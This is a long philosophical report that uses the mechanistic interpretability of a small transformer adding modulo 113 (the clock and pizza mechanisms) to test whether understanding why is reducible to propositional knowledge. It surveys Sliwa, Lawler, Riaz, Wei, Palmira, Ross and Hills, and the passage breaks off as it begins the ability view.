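# Does mechanistic explanation of a neural network give understanding beyond propositional knowledge?

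## The question, and a network whose mechanism has been worked out

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that explains what a neural network does in terms of the parts and processes inside it. A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with many adjustable constants, called weights. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. When the trained network runs on an input, the formula also produces intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to the output. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

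Anyone with a copy of a network can print all of these numbers, but the printout explains almost nothing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this difficulty to the fact that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore look for structure in the numbers. A feature is a pattern of activity that represents something identifiable, such as an edge in a photograph or a negation in a sentence. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform an identifiable computation. A mechanistic explanation of a behaviour states which parts produce it, what each does and how they fit together.

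A mechanistic explanation of a neural network may give a person only more facts about the network's internals, or it may give an understanding that goes beyond knowing any number of facts. Philosophers have argued about understanding in general since the end of the last century, usually using examples such as rusting metal and spilled coffee. Neural networks are an unusually clean case for that argument because a researcher can look up every weight and activation, and nothing about the mechanism is out of reach in principle. This report covers the person's understanding, not whether the network itself understands anything.

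### Knowing that, knowing why, understanding why

Propositional knowledge is knowing that something is the case. The traditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses as its point of comparison, defines it as justified true belief. A woman knows that it is raining if she believes it is, it is raining, and she has good grounds for the belief, such as seeing the rain through a window.

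In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has excellent evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief was true and he had good grounds for it, yet hardly anybody would say that he knew, because it was true by luck. Philosophers usually keep the three conditions and add a fourth to exclude such luck, though they have never agreed on how to word it. They also disagree about whether such luck would prevent someone from understanding.

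Knowing why looks like a special case of knowing that, or propositional knowledge. If somebody knows that an iron bar rusted because moisture in the air reached it, then she knows why it rusted. On the standard account, to know why p is just to know a true proposition of the form "p because q", which I will call a because-claim.

Understanding why the bar rusted seems to require more, though it is hard to say what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws two contrasts between knowledge and understanding. Knowledge can be as easy to acquire as glancing out of the window, while understanding usually takes work. Knowledge can also be isolated, since a person can know that it is raining without knowing why or what rain consists of. The things people understand tend to be connected. Both contrasts are separate from the satisfying feeling of understanding something. Conspiracy theorists often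 have that feeling, and the philosopher Henk de Regt has argued that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

Understanding a whole subject, such as quantum mechanics or the American Civil War, differs from understanding why something happened. Someone can understand why a cup of coffee spilled (the table was knocked) without knowing any fluid dynamics. With networks, "Why did the network answer 17?" and the broader "Why does it get every such sum right?" are questions about understanding why, whereas "how transformers work" names a subject. The question below concerns understanding why, because that kind of understanding might just be knowledge of a because-claim, perhaps together with some further facts. If it is, there is no extra state to look for.

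When a person understands from a mechanistic explanation why a network behaves as it does, does that understanding consist entirely of propositional knowledge?

Reductionism is the view that understanding why something is so consists in propositional knowledge. Non-reductionists deny this, either because they think such understanding requires something that propositional knowledge does not supply, or because they think it can exist without that knowledge. Reductionists can hold that understanding why takes a great deal of propositional knowledge, not just knowledge of a single claim of the form "p because q".

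### A network that adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113 and then worked out how it gets the answers. Adding modulo 113 is clock arithmetic with 113 hours instead of 12. You add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 60 plus 70 is 130, which becomes 17. By the field's standards this is an old result about a toy network, but it is a useful example because later papers keep returning to it and the explanation is short enough to give in full.

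The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut down to a single layer. An embedding table turns each number from 0 to 112 into a list of 128 values. An attention step then gathers the information about a and b into one place. The result goes to 512 units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A last set of weights turns the units' outputs into 113 scores, one for each candidate answer c, and the candidate with the highest score is the network's answer.

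Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it got the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, as a network does when it has memorised its examples. After around 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. A table of memorised answers cannot produce correct answers for pairs that are not in it, so by then the weights had to encode some method for working them out.

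The method that Nanda and colleagues describe starts by turning numbers into angles. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced equally around a circle, each is about 3.19 degrees on from the last, so 60 is at 191.15 degrees and 70 is at 223.01 degrees. The embedding table contains the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of the point on the circle. It contains them for several circles, each with a different frequency, a whole number k. On the circle of frequency k, neighbouring numbers are k of those steps apart instead of one. At k = 35, for instance, they are 111.5 degrees apart.

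Adding the two numbers is now a matter of adding the two angles, and 191.15 plus 223.01 is 414.16 degrees, or one full turn and 54.16 degrees over. That is exactly where 17 sits. The "modulo" part comes free, because a full turn on a circle leads back to the start. But the network has only coordinates to work with, so it needs a way to get the coordinates of the combined angle from those of the two separate ones. School trigonometry supplies it. With x for the angle of a and y for the angle of b:

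cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 60 and 70 at k = 1, the first line is (−0.981)(−0.731) − (−0.193)(−0.682), which comes to 0.59, the cosine of 54.16 degrees. According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention step and the layer of units together compute these combinations.

What remains is to score the candidates. If z is the angle of a candidate c, a third identity gives

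cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

and this is largest, at 1, when the candidate's angle matches the combined angle. The values cos z and sin z do not depend on the input, so they can sit in the last set of weights as constants, and this step needs nothing beyond a weighted sum. The network does the same on every circle and adds up the results. Written out in full, and leaving aside that some circles count for more than others, the score of a candidate c is the sum, over the frequencies k in use, of

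cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

When a is 60 and b is 70, the candidate c = 17 makes a + b − c equal to 113. Every term is then the cosine of a whole number of turns, which is 1 for every k. Every other candidate gives a cosine below 1 on every circle.

In principle, one circle would therefore be enough, but the margin would be very small. With k = 1 alone, the neighbour 18 scores 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, 17, and a little noise in the weights could reverse the order. At k = 35, 18 scores only −0.37, but that frequency is no better overall, because 59 is next to 17 on its circle and scores 0.998. The wrong numbers that score close to 17 differ from circle to circle. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five frequencies, and the arithmetic below, which weights them equally, shows how they separate 17 from the other candidates.

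| Frequency k | c = 17 (correct) | c = 18 | c = 59 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.998 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | −0.77 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.65 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 0.12 | 2.59 |

The table includes 33 because it and 1 are the highest-scoring wrong answers to this sum. Three of the five circles give 33 nearly the same score as 17, but its total score is only about half that of 17.

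### How Nanda and colleagues tested the account

This explanation is elegant enough to be suspicious, so it needs checking. Some of the evidence comes from inspecting the network's weights and outputs directly. The embedding table has appreciable content at only six frequencies, and only five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) play a significant part later in the network. The last set of weights could combine the units in any number of ways, but it consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. A weighted sum of just the five cosine terms accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores over all inputs and all candidates.

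The stronger evidence comes from interfering with the network. Nanda and colleagues measured the effects by the loss, a number that is low when the network gives correct answers with confidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss markedly, while removing any one of the others did no harm. When they instead removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent. So the network did better when confined to the frequencies in the explanation, presumably because the rest was residue from its memorising phase or noise.

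Nanda and colleagues ran a similar test one step earlier, on the layer of units. Keeping only the part of the units' activity that lies along the ten patterns halved the loss. Removing that part instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than assigning every answer the same probability. The activity of 433 of the 512 units also follows a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency fairly closely. Replacing the activity of those 433 with the formula raised the loss by 3 per cent and did not change the accuracy.

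This is much stronger evidence than most claims about the inside of a network have. It shows that the network does its computation with the five frequencies and that the scores have very nearly the predicted form. It is weaker evidence about the steps in between. A formula that fits a unit's activity describes the unit's output but doesn't explain how the unit produces it, given that all the unit can do is replace negative sums with zero. Much of the later work has tried to explain this.

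### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the method described above "Clock" and found that networks very like the one Nanda and colleagues studied can use a different method. They trained networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, in which the input affects how much each position contributes, and others had attention fixed so that every position always contributed equally. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers on circles.

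The clock method requires multiplying one cosine by another, which the networks with fixed attention can't easily do. They can easily average, though. The midpoint between the points for a and b lies inside the circle, either in the direction of half their combined angle or directly opposite. For 60 and 70, half the combined angle is the angle of 65, and doubling it gives the angle of 130, which is the same as the angle of 17. Each possible answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, which is why the method is called "Pizza", and a network can get the answer by determining which slice contains the midpoint. This requires nothing more complex than absolute values, which units that cut off negative sums can easily compute.

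The two methods produce different scores. The pizza method multiplies every term by an additional factor, |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, where p is the modulus, because the midpoint of two nearly opposite points lies close to the centre, where all the slices meet. With modulus 113, 37 and 93 add up to 17, as 60 and 70 do. The clock method gives the correct answer the same score for both pairs. The pizza method with k = 1 alone gives it 0.96 for 60 and 70 but 0.014 for 37 and 93. Other frequencies compensate (at k = 35 the second pair gets 0.47), so here too a network needs several circles.

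Zhong and colleagues found this dependence on a − b in the network with fixed attention and much less of it in the one with ordinary attention. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. They then trained many networks with attention set between fixed and ordinary, and found a fairly sharp switch from one method to the other, at a point that depended on the network's width. By a strict criterion, only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers on circles. The others used lines or stranger curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

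Two networks can give the same answer to every sum by different mechanisms. A person who knows that a network adds perfectly, and that networks of this type "add angles on a circle", may therefore still be wrong about why it answered 17.

### How complete the account is, and how far it reaches

Researchers still dispute how much of this holds. One complaint is that the explanation is incomplete. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out that Nanda and colleagues had described the inputs and outputs of the layer of units but had not explained how the layer turns one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had checked the layer by running every possible input through it. Yip and colleagues think this check gives no understanding of how the layer works, since it merely repeats the layer's behaviour case by case. They measure how well someone understands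 a component by how little computation it then takes to verify what the component does.

Yip and colleagues supplied the missing explanation for pizza networks. Each unit responds to the midpoint with a certain offset in angle, and passes its result on with almost exactly twice that offset. The offsets are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up hundreds of units is like finding the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. That area is a multiple of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This result let them put limits on the layer's error without running every pair. They also explained why the scores of networks that use the pizza method often look more like clock scores than they should. These networks use further circles, at double the main frequencies, to make up for pairs that lie nearly opposite each other. This matters for the evidence above, because it means that clock-like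 scores do not prove that a network uses the clock method.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. They downloaded the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the clock and the pizza, grouped the units by frequency, and looked at what each group receives as a whole. In a clock, the inputs should have collapsed onto a circle by this stage, with one point for each possible sum. They found a filled disc in both networks, which is the pattern that averaging produces. They then trained hundreds more networks and found that those with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable in this respect.

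If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the middle step of the explanation above is wrong, or at least misplaced, for networks of this kind. The first and last steps would still hold, since numbers become points on a few circles and the scores peak where a + b − c is a multiple of the modulus. But they worked with modulus 59 and did not re-examine the network that adds modulo 113. Their theorem also assumes that each unit receives one wave in a plus one wave in b at the same frequency. Their evidence for this assumption comes largely from earlier work by an overlapping team.

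That earlier work, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), offers a way to reconcile the findings by treating the clock, the pizza and the solutions of simpler networks without attention as versions of one procedure. The procedure is modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. A frequency gives a similar but blurrier clue. In the example of 60 and 70, the circle with k = 35 narrows the answer down to 17 and its near neighbours on that circle, the closest being 59 and 88. The circle with k = 1 narrows it down to 17 and numbers such as 16 and 18, so only 17 ranks high on both. McCracken and colleagues prove, on the same assumption about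 the units, that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found about that many in networks trained on moduli of widely different sizes. A network can work with one frequency, but such solutions have poor margins and training rarely produces them.

Whether this restores one explanation or merely redescribes two depends partly on how much detail an explanation should include. The clock and the pizza are the same when described only as using circles that each rule out different candidates, but they differ in which pairs of numbers cause problems for a single circle.

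The 2026 literature still disagrees about how complete the explanation is. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) calls the algorithm for modular addition fully reverse-engineered. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) claims an end-to-end account of two-layer networks, including how training arrives at the solution. In that account, several frequencies compete within each unit, and their strength and alignment at random initialization determine which one wins. The word "fully" deserves some caution, because the middle layer was until recently a black box and its contents were recently in dispute.

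The evidence on how far the account extends is more encouraging, though piecemeal. *The Discrete-Log Clock* applies it to multiplication modulo 113. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 in this arithmetic, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸, so their product is 3¹², which is 2. In a network trained on multiplication, the waves show up cleanly only when one searches for them in the exponents rather than in the numbers themselves. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model trained to add pictures of numbers.

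*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) surveys results showing that large language models, which nobody trained specifically on modular addition, also place numbers on several circles at once when they do ordinary sums. Models are also known to have a circle with 12 positions for the months and one with 7 for the weekdays. But Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" with the same base-10 machinery it uses for any other addition. Somebody who had mastered the toy network and extrapolated from it would have correctly predicted the circles in ordinary sums, but would have wrongly expected the model to answer the month question using the circle for months.

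### Three people

We can use this example to ask the philosophical question about particular people. Suppose the network with modulus 113 has just output 17 for 60 plus 70, and three people each have a different relation to that fact.

A researcher whom the hearer has every reason to trust told her, "It answered 17 because it places the numbers on several circles and gives the highest score to the candidate whose position on all of them matches the sum." This explanation is worded loosely enough to be true however the dispute over the middle step is resolved. She believes it on good grounds, and her belief is not true by luck. By the standard account, she knows why the network answered 17. But that sentence is all she knows about the mechanism, and she could not say what a frequency is or why there are several circles instead of one.

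The archivist knows all of the network's roughly 225,000 weights without error, and he may also know the activations for all 12,769 pairs. Given time, he can calculate the 113 scores for any pair by multiplying and adding, and he can say what unit 300 does when the input is 60 and 70. But nobody has ever mentioned circles or frequencies to him, and he has not noticed any. He sees the network's answer of 17 for 60 and 70 only as the result of a very long sum.

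The analyst can follow the explanation when somebody else presents it, put it in her own words, and apply it to pairs she has not seen before. Above all, she can answer what-if questions about how the outcome would differ if some part or condition changed. If a colleague leaves only the frequency 35 in place, the analyst will predict, before anyone runs the network, that 59 and 88 become hard to tell from 17. If the colleague wonders whether a new network uses the clock or the pizza, the analyst will propose comparing 60 and 70 with 37 and 93, one circle at a time. She has not memorized the archivist's numbers and may have to look most of them up.

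Few people would deny that the analyst understands why the network answered 17, but it is harder to say what she has that the other two lack. Reductionists would explain the difference by further facts that she knows and they do not, and she plainly knows some. Non-reductionists think no such facts will fully explain it. Some say she also has an ability, and others say she has a mental model of how the parts depend on one another.

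## The view that understanding why is knowing enough facts

The case for reductionism begins with what an explanation contains. In the 1980s the philosopher David Lewis argued that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which is long. Lawler quotes his example of a car crash in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*. One person blames a bald tyre, another the driver's drunkenness, and a third the bad upbringing that made the driver so reckless. Lewis thought that the three need not disagree, since the history includes all of these causes and each person has picked the one that matters for his own inquiry. Jaegwon Kim similarly held that a person who has an explanation knows that one thing depends on another in the right way. This is knowledge of a proposition, like knowing that it is raining.

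Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, calls this the dominant view in the philosophy of science and traces it to Aristotle, who equated understanding with knowledge of causes. Peter Lipton held that understanding is simply more knowledge rather than a higher state. James Woodward's theory of explanation centres on what-if questions, and someone who holds the knowledge view can count each correct answer as another piece of knowledge. Kareem Khalifa holds that people understand something better the more they grasp of the web of correct explanations for it, and the more closely their grasp resembles scientific knowledge. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, writes that "Moral understanding is a species of knowledge" and treats grasping why something is so as a way of knowing it. Christoph Kelp's condition for understanding is that a person knows enough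 to be at least very likely to give a well-founded explanation.

Sliwa (2014), in *Understanding and Knowing*, defends the simplest version of this view, that a person understands why something is so if and only if she knows why it is so. She stresses that this assumes little, because if ordinary knowledge can account for understanding, nobody has to postulate a special state of grasping and explain what it is.

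### How people use "knows why" and "understands why"

The sentence "The analyst understands why the network answered 17, but she doesn't know why it did" sounds like a contradiction, and Sliwa argues that it is one.

Sliwa considers another explanation, that such sentences might be true but strange to say. "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining" is strange in this way, because the speaker undercuts her own assertion. It stops being strange after an "if", as in "If it's raining and I don't know it, then there is something I don't know." The sentence about the analyst is still strange after an "if", so Sliwa concludes that the fault lies in its meaning, and that understanding why entails knowing why.

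The reverse sentence, "The hearer knows why the network answered 17, but she doesn't understand why", sounds fine. This is a problem for Sliwa, because it shouldn't sound fine if the two states are the same. She replies that people sometimes say "knows why" of someone who knows only that a certain sentence is true, without knowing what it means. She also points out that if John knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, speakers readily infer that there is something about the fire he doesn't know. Someone who thinks John may lack only an ability has no obvious reason to accept that inference. But this evidence is weak, because people who don't understand a fire are nearly always ignorant of something about it, and the inference would sound good for that reason alone.

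Evidence from other languages doesn't settle whether understanding why is the same as knowing why, because a language can have two words for one state or one word for two. Hannon cites the philosopher Alison Hills's finding that French, German, Russian, Hebrew and several other languages have separate verbs for knowing and understanding. Riaz asked bilingual acquaintances about Urdu and found that one word, *samajh*, translates both "understanding why" and "knowledge why", and she could not find a context in which the two differed.

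Palmira offers a more direct challenge in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, accepting that the sentences sound as Sliwa reports but blaming a mistake that speakers share. They take it for granted that knowing why and understanding why are the same, so a sentence that separates them sounds wrong. As evidence, Palmira notes that a listener could naturally protest, "Hey, wait a minute. I thought that knowledge and understanding are the same". Whether such a protest sounds natural is a standard test for what speakers take for granted. The mistake would be easy to make, since a firefighter who has examined a burnt house usually both knows and understands why it burned.

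On this explanation, speakers assume that knowing why and understanding why are identical, so "knows why but doesn't understand why" should sound as odd as "understands why but doesn't know why", but it sounds less odd. We would expect this asymmetry if understanding why includes knowing why and requires something more, which may or may not be further knowledge.

### Adding facts to the because-claim

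The hearer from the earlier example knows one explanatory fact about the circles, but she seems not to understand why the network answered 17. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard illustrated the same difficulty with a house fire. A father tells his young son that faulty wiring burned the house down, but the boy has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Both know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, but only the father seems to understand why it burned down.

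Sliwa argues that the father knows more than his son, while non-reductionists conclude that he must have something besides propositional knowledge. The father already knew that people burn houses for the insurance money, that heaters can set curtains on fire and that frayed cables throw sparks. When he learns that the wiring caused the fire, he can rule out arson and the heater, and can go on to wonder whether it was a fuse or a cable. His son may learn little more than that nobody lit the fire on purpose. They learn different amounts from the same sentence, and on Sliwa's account a better understanding is simply more knowledge.

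The analyst differs from the hearer in the same way that the father differs from the son. She knows that a network can memorise its training pairs and that it might instead have learned to add digit by digit. When she learns that it uses circles, she can rule out both possibilities, which the hearer had never considered.

Sliwa accepts that the son and the hearer do understand a little, which many people will resist. She thinks this is hard to believe only when we imagine them knowing less than the story says. A boy who thinks "faulty wiring" could mean lightning does not understand why the house burned down, but he also doesn't know that faulty wiring burned it down. He knows only that something the adults call "faulty wiring" did.

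In a 2017 article on moral understanding, Sliwa set a stricter condition. As Palmira quotes her, a person understands why something is so if and only if they have "a sufficient amount of knowledge why" it is so. The amount depends on which possibilities the person recognises and excludes, and how much is sufficient depends on the context. Sliwa can therefore say that the hearer knows why the network answered 17 but, by the standards of a seminar on interpretability, does not understand why.

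Sliwa admits that amounts of knowledge are hard to compare. A simple count of known propositions would rank the archivist, who has memorized every weight, far above the analyst.

Lawler thinks the missing knowledge is the kind that answers a follow-up question, an idea she borrows from the philosopher Bradford Skow. For example, if someone says that Suzy threw a rock because Billy had been ignoring her again, we can ask why Billy was ignoring her, which is a question about an earlier cause. We can also ask, "What does that have to do with it?", which is a question about the link between the two events. An answer to the second question gives the facts or principles that connect them, such as the process that led from cause to effect, a mechanism or a law.

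On Lawler's account, knowing why requires only the information that one thing depends on another, while understanding why also requires an answer to this follow-up question. The boy may have a rough idea of what faulty wiring is, and may even guess that the house would have survived without it, but still be unable to say how this fault led to this fire. People who don't rely on someone else's word can have the same gap. A chemist may establish by reliable tests that introducing oxygen caused a reaction but have only hypotheses about how.

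Interpretability researchers are often in the chemist's position. Suppose a researcher removes frequencies from the modular-addition network one at a time and records how much each removal hurts performance. She learns which five matter and how much, which excludes a great many possibilities, but she has no idea how circles relate to sums. If understanding depends on how many possibilities a person excludes, she understands a good deal. Lawler would say that she knows why the network answers as it does but doesn't yet understand why. That seems the better description, because the amount she knows matters less than whether it includes the link between circles and sums.

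Although Hannon lists Lawler among the opponents of reductionism, Lawler's added requirement is information, which a person can know like any other. Her argument therefore separates understanding why from knowing a bare because-claim, but not from propositional knowledge in general. Lawler calls knowing both the because-claim and what establishes the connection "non-shallow knowledge-why". She does not equate this with understanding, because understanding might also require certain abilities or a special attitude. A reductionist can accept her condition without adding those further requirements.

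Riaz describes a third addition, which she calls "knowing why why". Her example is Jane Austen's *Emma*, in which Emma mocks the talkative Miss Bates at a picnic and Mr Knightley tells her why this was wrong: Miss Bates is poor, was once better off and deserved compassion. At the picnic, knowing these reasons is enough for understanding. In a discussion of moral philosophy, somebody might also expect Mr Knightley to know why they are reasons. He would then know both that P because Q and that P because Q *because* R. Riaz points out that this is still knowledge of a proposition, though a longer one.

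Lawler's addition and Riaz's are close, but a person could have one without the other. A student might memorize a mechanism as a list of separate facts and never notice that these facts connect the cause to the effect. Lawler herself says that such a person has no explanatory story until they have pieced the propositions together. Riaz's longer proposition states how those propositions fit together.

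### The additions for 60 plus 70

For the network's answer of 17, the additions make a ladder of propositions:

1. **The because-claim.** The network answered 17 because it places the numbers on several circles and gives the highest score to the candidate whose position on all of them matches the sum.
2. **More of the same, as Sliwa proposes.** The answer did not come from a memorised table. The network uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The closest wrong candidates were 1 and 33, which score about half as much as 17 if all the circles count equally.
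3. **What establishes the connection, as Lawler proposes.** On the circle of frequency k, a candidate c scores cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). For c = 17, a + b − c is 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1. Because 113 is prime, no other candidate gives a whole number of turns on any of the five circles, so all the others score less. The network outputs the candidate with the highest total.
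4. **Why the because-claim explains the answer, as Riaz proposes.** The match on the circles explains the answer 17 because a difference of 113 disappears on every circle, and because the scoring step reaches its maximum exactly where the angles coincide.

The analyst knows all four of these, while the hearer knows only the first. A reductionist will say that this is the only difference between them, and that the analyst's extra knowledge explains anything she can do that the hearer can't.

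The ladder leaves out the step from two separate angles to the combined one because that step is disputed, and nobody can know a false proposition. If the product formula that Nanda and colleagues gave for the step is wrong, people who learned it from them knew one fewer proposition than they thought.

### Yu Wei's logics of understanding why

Logicians have turned the last addition into a formula. Write t:p for "t is an explanation of p", K for "the person knows that" and ∃t for "there is some t such that". Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, starts from an older logic in which knowing why p is

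∃t K(t:p)

In words, there is a particular explanation that the person knows to be an explanation of p. Putting K first, as in K∃t(t:p), would mean only that she knows that p has some explanation, which anyone can know about the network without having heard of circles.

Understanding why p, in Wei's own earlier logic, is

∃t₁∃t₂ K(t₂:(t₁:p))

Here there is a particular t₂ that the person knows explains why t₁ explains p. If p is the answer 17, then t₁ is the match on the circles and t₂ is the set of facts about whole turns and cosines. The hearer satisfies the first formula, but only the analyst satisfies the second.

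The two formulas distinguish only two conditions, but people's understanding varies more finely. Khalifa distinguishes minimal understanding, everyday understanding, the understanding of a typical scientist, and an ideal. Wei's 2026 logic represents this range with numbered levels. Level 1 is minimal understanding and coincides with knowing why, level 2 is everyday understanding, some higher level is the scientist's, and ideal understanding means meeting every finite level. Each explanation has a grade, and a person reaches level n if the same explanation, of grade n or higher, is available to her in every situation her knowledge leaves open. The logic can also express that one person understands why p better than another, which is true when the other person at least knows that p and the first reaches a higher level.

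Under one of the rules, which suits the networks well, a person can combine two explanations available in different situations into "one or the other", but the combination has a lower grade than either. Suppose someone knows that a new network uses either the clock or the pizza method but can't tell which. If each explanation has grade 2, the combination has grade 1 at most. So unless she has a better explanation, she lacks everyday understanding of why that network answers as it does.

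Whoever sets up the model assigns the grades. For Wei, a higher standard can mean a more specific explanation, a better integrated one or one that holds up under changed conditions, depending on the application. The modeller can therefore use the logic to state that the analyst understands better than the hearer, and to work out what follows, without saying why the analyst understands better.

Wei still treats understanding as more than knowledge, and so does not count knowing that p as level zero of understanding why p. Reductionists can accept this, because everybody agrees that understanding why the network answered 17 takes more than knowing that it did. The earlier formula for understanding why involves no state of the person except knowledge, so a reductionist could adopt it unchanged. The newer logic is less clear, because it requires an explanation to be "available" to the particular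 person without defining availability. The logic fits reductionism if an explanation is available to her whenever she knows that it is correct, but if it is available only when she can use it, understanding why also requires an ability.

### Palmira's regress

Besides answering the argument from language, Palmira claims that Sliwa's 2017 thesis leads to an infinite regress. Palmira argues that a person understands why p only if they have excluded the possibilities that matter in the context. When a friend dies of small cell carcinoma, for example, a conversation among doctors requires distinctions between types of lung cancer that a conversation among neighbours does not. Someone who excluded the right possibilities while knowing nothing about the context would just be lucky, and Palmira thinks such luck is incompatible with understanding through knowledge. So the person must also know enough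 about the context. But that requires excluding further possibilities, and which of those matter depends on a second context, which the person must also know enough about. Because this repeats without end, the person would have to exclude infinitely many possibilities before understanding anything.

The weak point is the demand that the analyst know about the context at all. A standard can apply to people who have never heard of it. A child may count as tall in a nursery and short on a basketball court without knowing where she is. Similarly, if the analyst has tested a new network, one circle at a time, and ruled out the pizza method, she has ruled it out whether or not she knows that her listeners were worried about it. She may be lucky that they ask about the possibility she checked, but a student whose exam happens to cover the chapter she revised is lucky in the same way and still knows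 the answers.

Palmira's argument has a second gap. Sliwa's claim about context concerns how much knowledge is sufficient for understanding. Palmira extends it to how much is sufficient for knowing about a context, which Sliwa never did. If ordinary knowledge of one's surroundings is enough, the series ends after one step.

Even if the regress argument succeeded, it would not refute most of reductionism. Sliwa's earlier version sets no threshold, so the regress cannot start. Palmira also exempts Kelp, on the grounds that his condition mentions giving an explanation and might be met by knowing how to do something. But if Kelp means practical know-how, his view may not be reductionism about *propositional* knowledge at all.

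### Ross's counterexample

Ross (2018), in *Is understanding reducible?*, argues against the claim that what a person knows fully determines how well she understands. He attributes this claim to Sliwa's later work and to Kelp. He thinks the simpler view that understanding why is just knowing why has already failed, because two people can both know why a house burned down while one understands it better.

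He examines small changes. If understanding consists in knowledge, only new knowledge or better connections within existing knowledge can directly improve it. So he looks for a case in which someone's understanding improves but her knowledge does not.

Annie, Brian and Carl begin with the same knowledge. They know that methane harms the environment, that the petroleum industry produces it and that supporting such industries is wrong, but they don't know that the meat industry does any harm. Annie then sees a headline about the meat industry's methane in a newspaper she knows to be reliable. Brian sees a similar headline on a conspiracy website, next to stories about faked Moon landings, and believes it. Both infer that the meat industry is morally problematic in the same way as the petroleum industry. Carl sees no such headline, and his beliefs don't change.

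Brian's belief that the meat industry produces methane is true, but he doesn't know it, because his source might just as easily have told him something false. Ross still finds it intuitive that Brian now understands why eating meat is wrong better than Carl does, and as well as Annie does, since Brian and Annie would give the same explanation. If Ross is right, a true belief that isn't knowledge has improved Brian's understanding.

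Reductionists can look for something else that Brian has come to know, but Ross rejects the obvious candidates. Brian knows that *if* an industry produces methane, it harms the environment, but he knew that from the start and so does Carl. Brian may also have inferred that the meat industry harms the environment, but this would not give him knowledge, just as a detective who knows that the butler is guilty if his prints are on the knife, and who believes for no good reason that they are, does not thereby know that the butler did it.

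A better reply builds on a suggestion that Ross credits to an anonymous reviewer. Kelp measures understanding by how close a person comes to complete and well-connected knowledge of the matter. Brian's true belief may bring him closer to that than Carl is, even if it isn't knowledge, and Annie is closer still. Ross calls this route promising but cautions that knowledge would then be only the standard for measuring understanding, not what understanding is made of. He also doubts that Annie understands better than Brian when their beliefs have the same content.

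A reductionist can give a blunter reply using Sliwa's evidence from language. "Brian understands why eating meat is wrong, but he doesn't know why" sounds contradictory, as her other examples do, so the reductionist can insist that Brian has merely hit on the right explanation. Ross finds it implausible that Brian has gained no understanding at all, and the dispute then depends on whose intuition about the case one shares. The counterexample damages reductionism more than the regress does, because the earlier reply gives up the idea that understanding consists of knowledge, and this one denies that Brian has made any progress in understanding.

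Even so, Brian gained only a true proposition, which he believes and connects with others. Ross himself calls the basic reductionist insight a good one and mentions a body of true beliefs that understanding might reduce to. On his view, someone who picked up all four rungs of the ladder from an unreliable website would understand no less than the analyst who learned them from careful experiments. That would show that the propositions need not amount to knowledge, but it would give no reason to think that a person needs anything besides propositions to understand.

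## The view that understanding why is an ability

Philosophers often say that understanding something requires "grasping" an explanation of it, but they seldom say what grasping is. In her 2016 article *Understanding Why*, Alison Hills takes the word fairly literally. Someone who has grasped a ball can turn it over or throw it. Hills thinks that someone who grasps that p because q similarly has the connection between p and q under her control and can do things with it. She calls this cognitive control and takes it to be a set of abilities.

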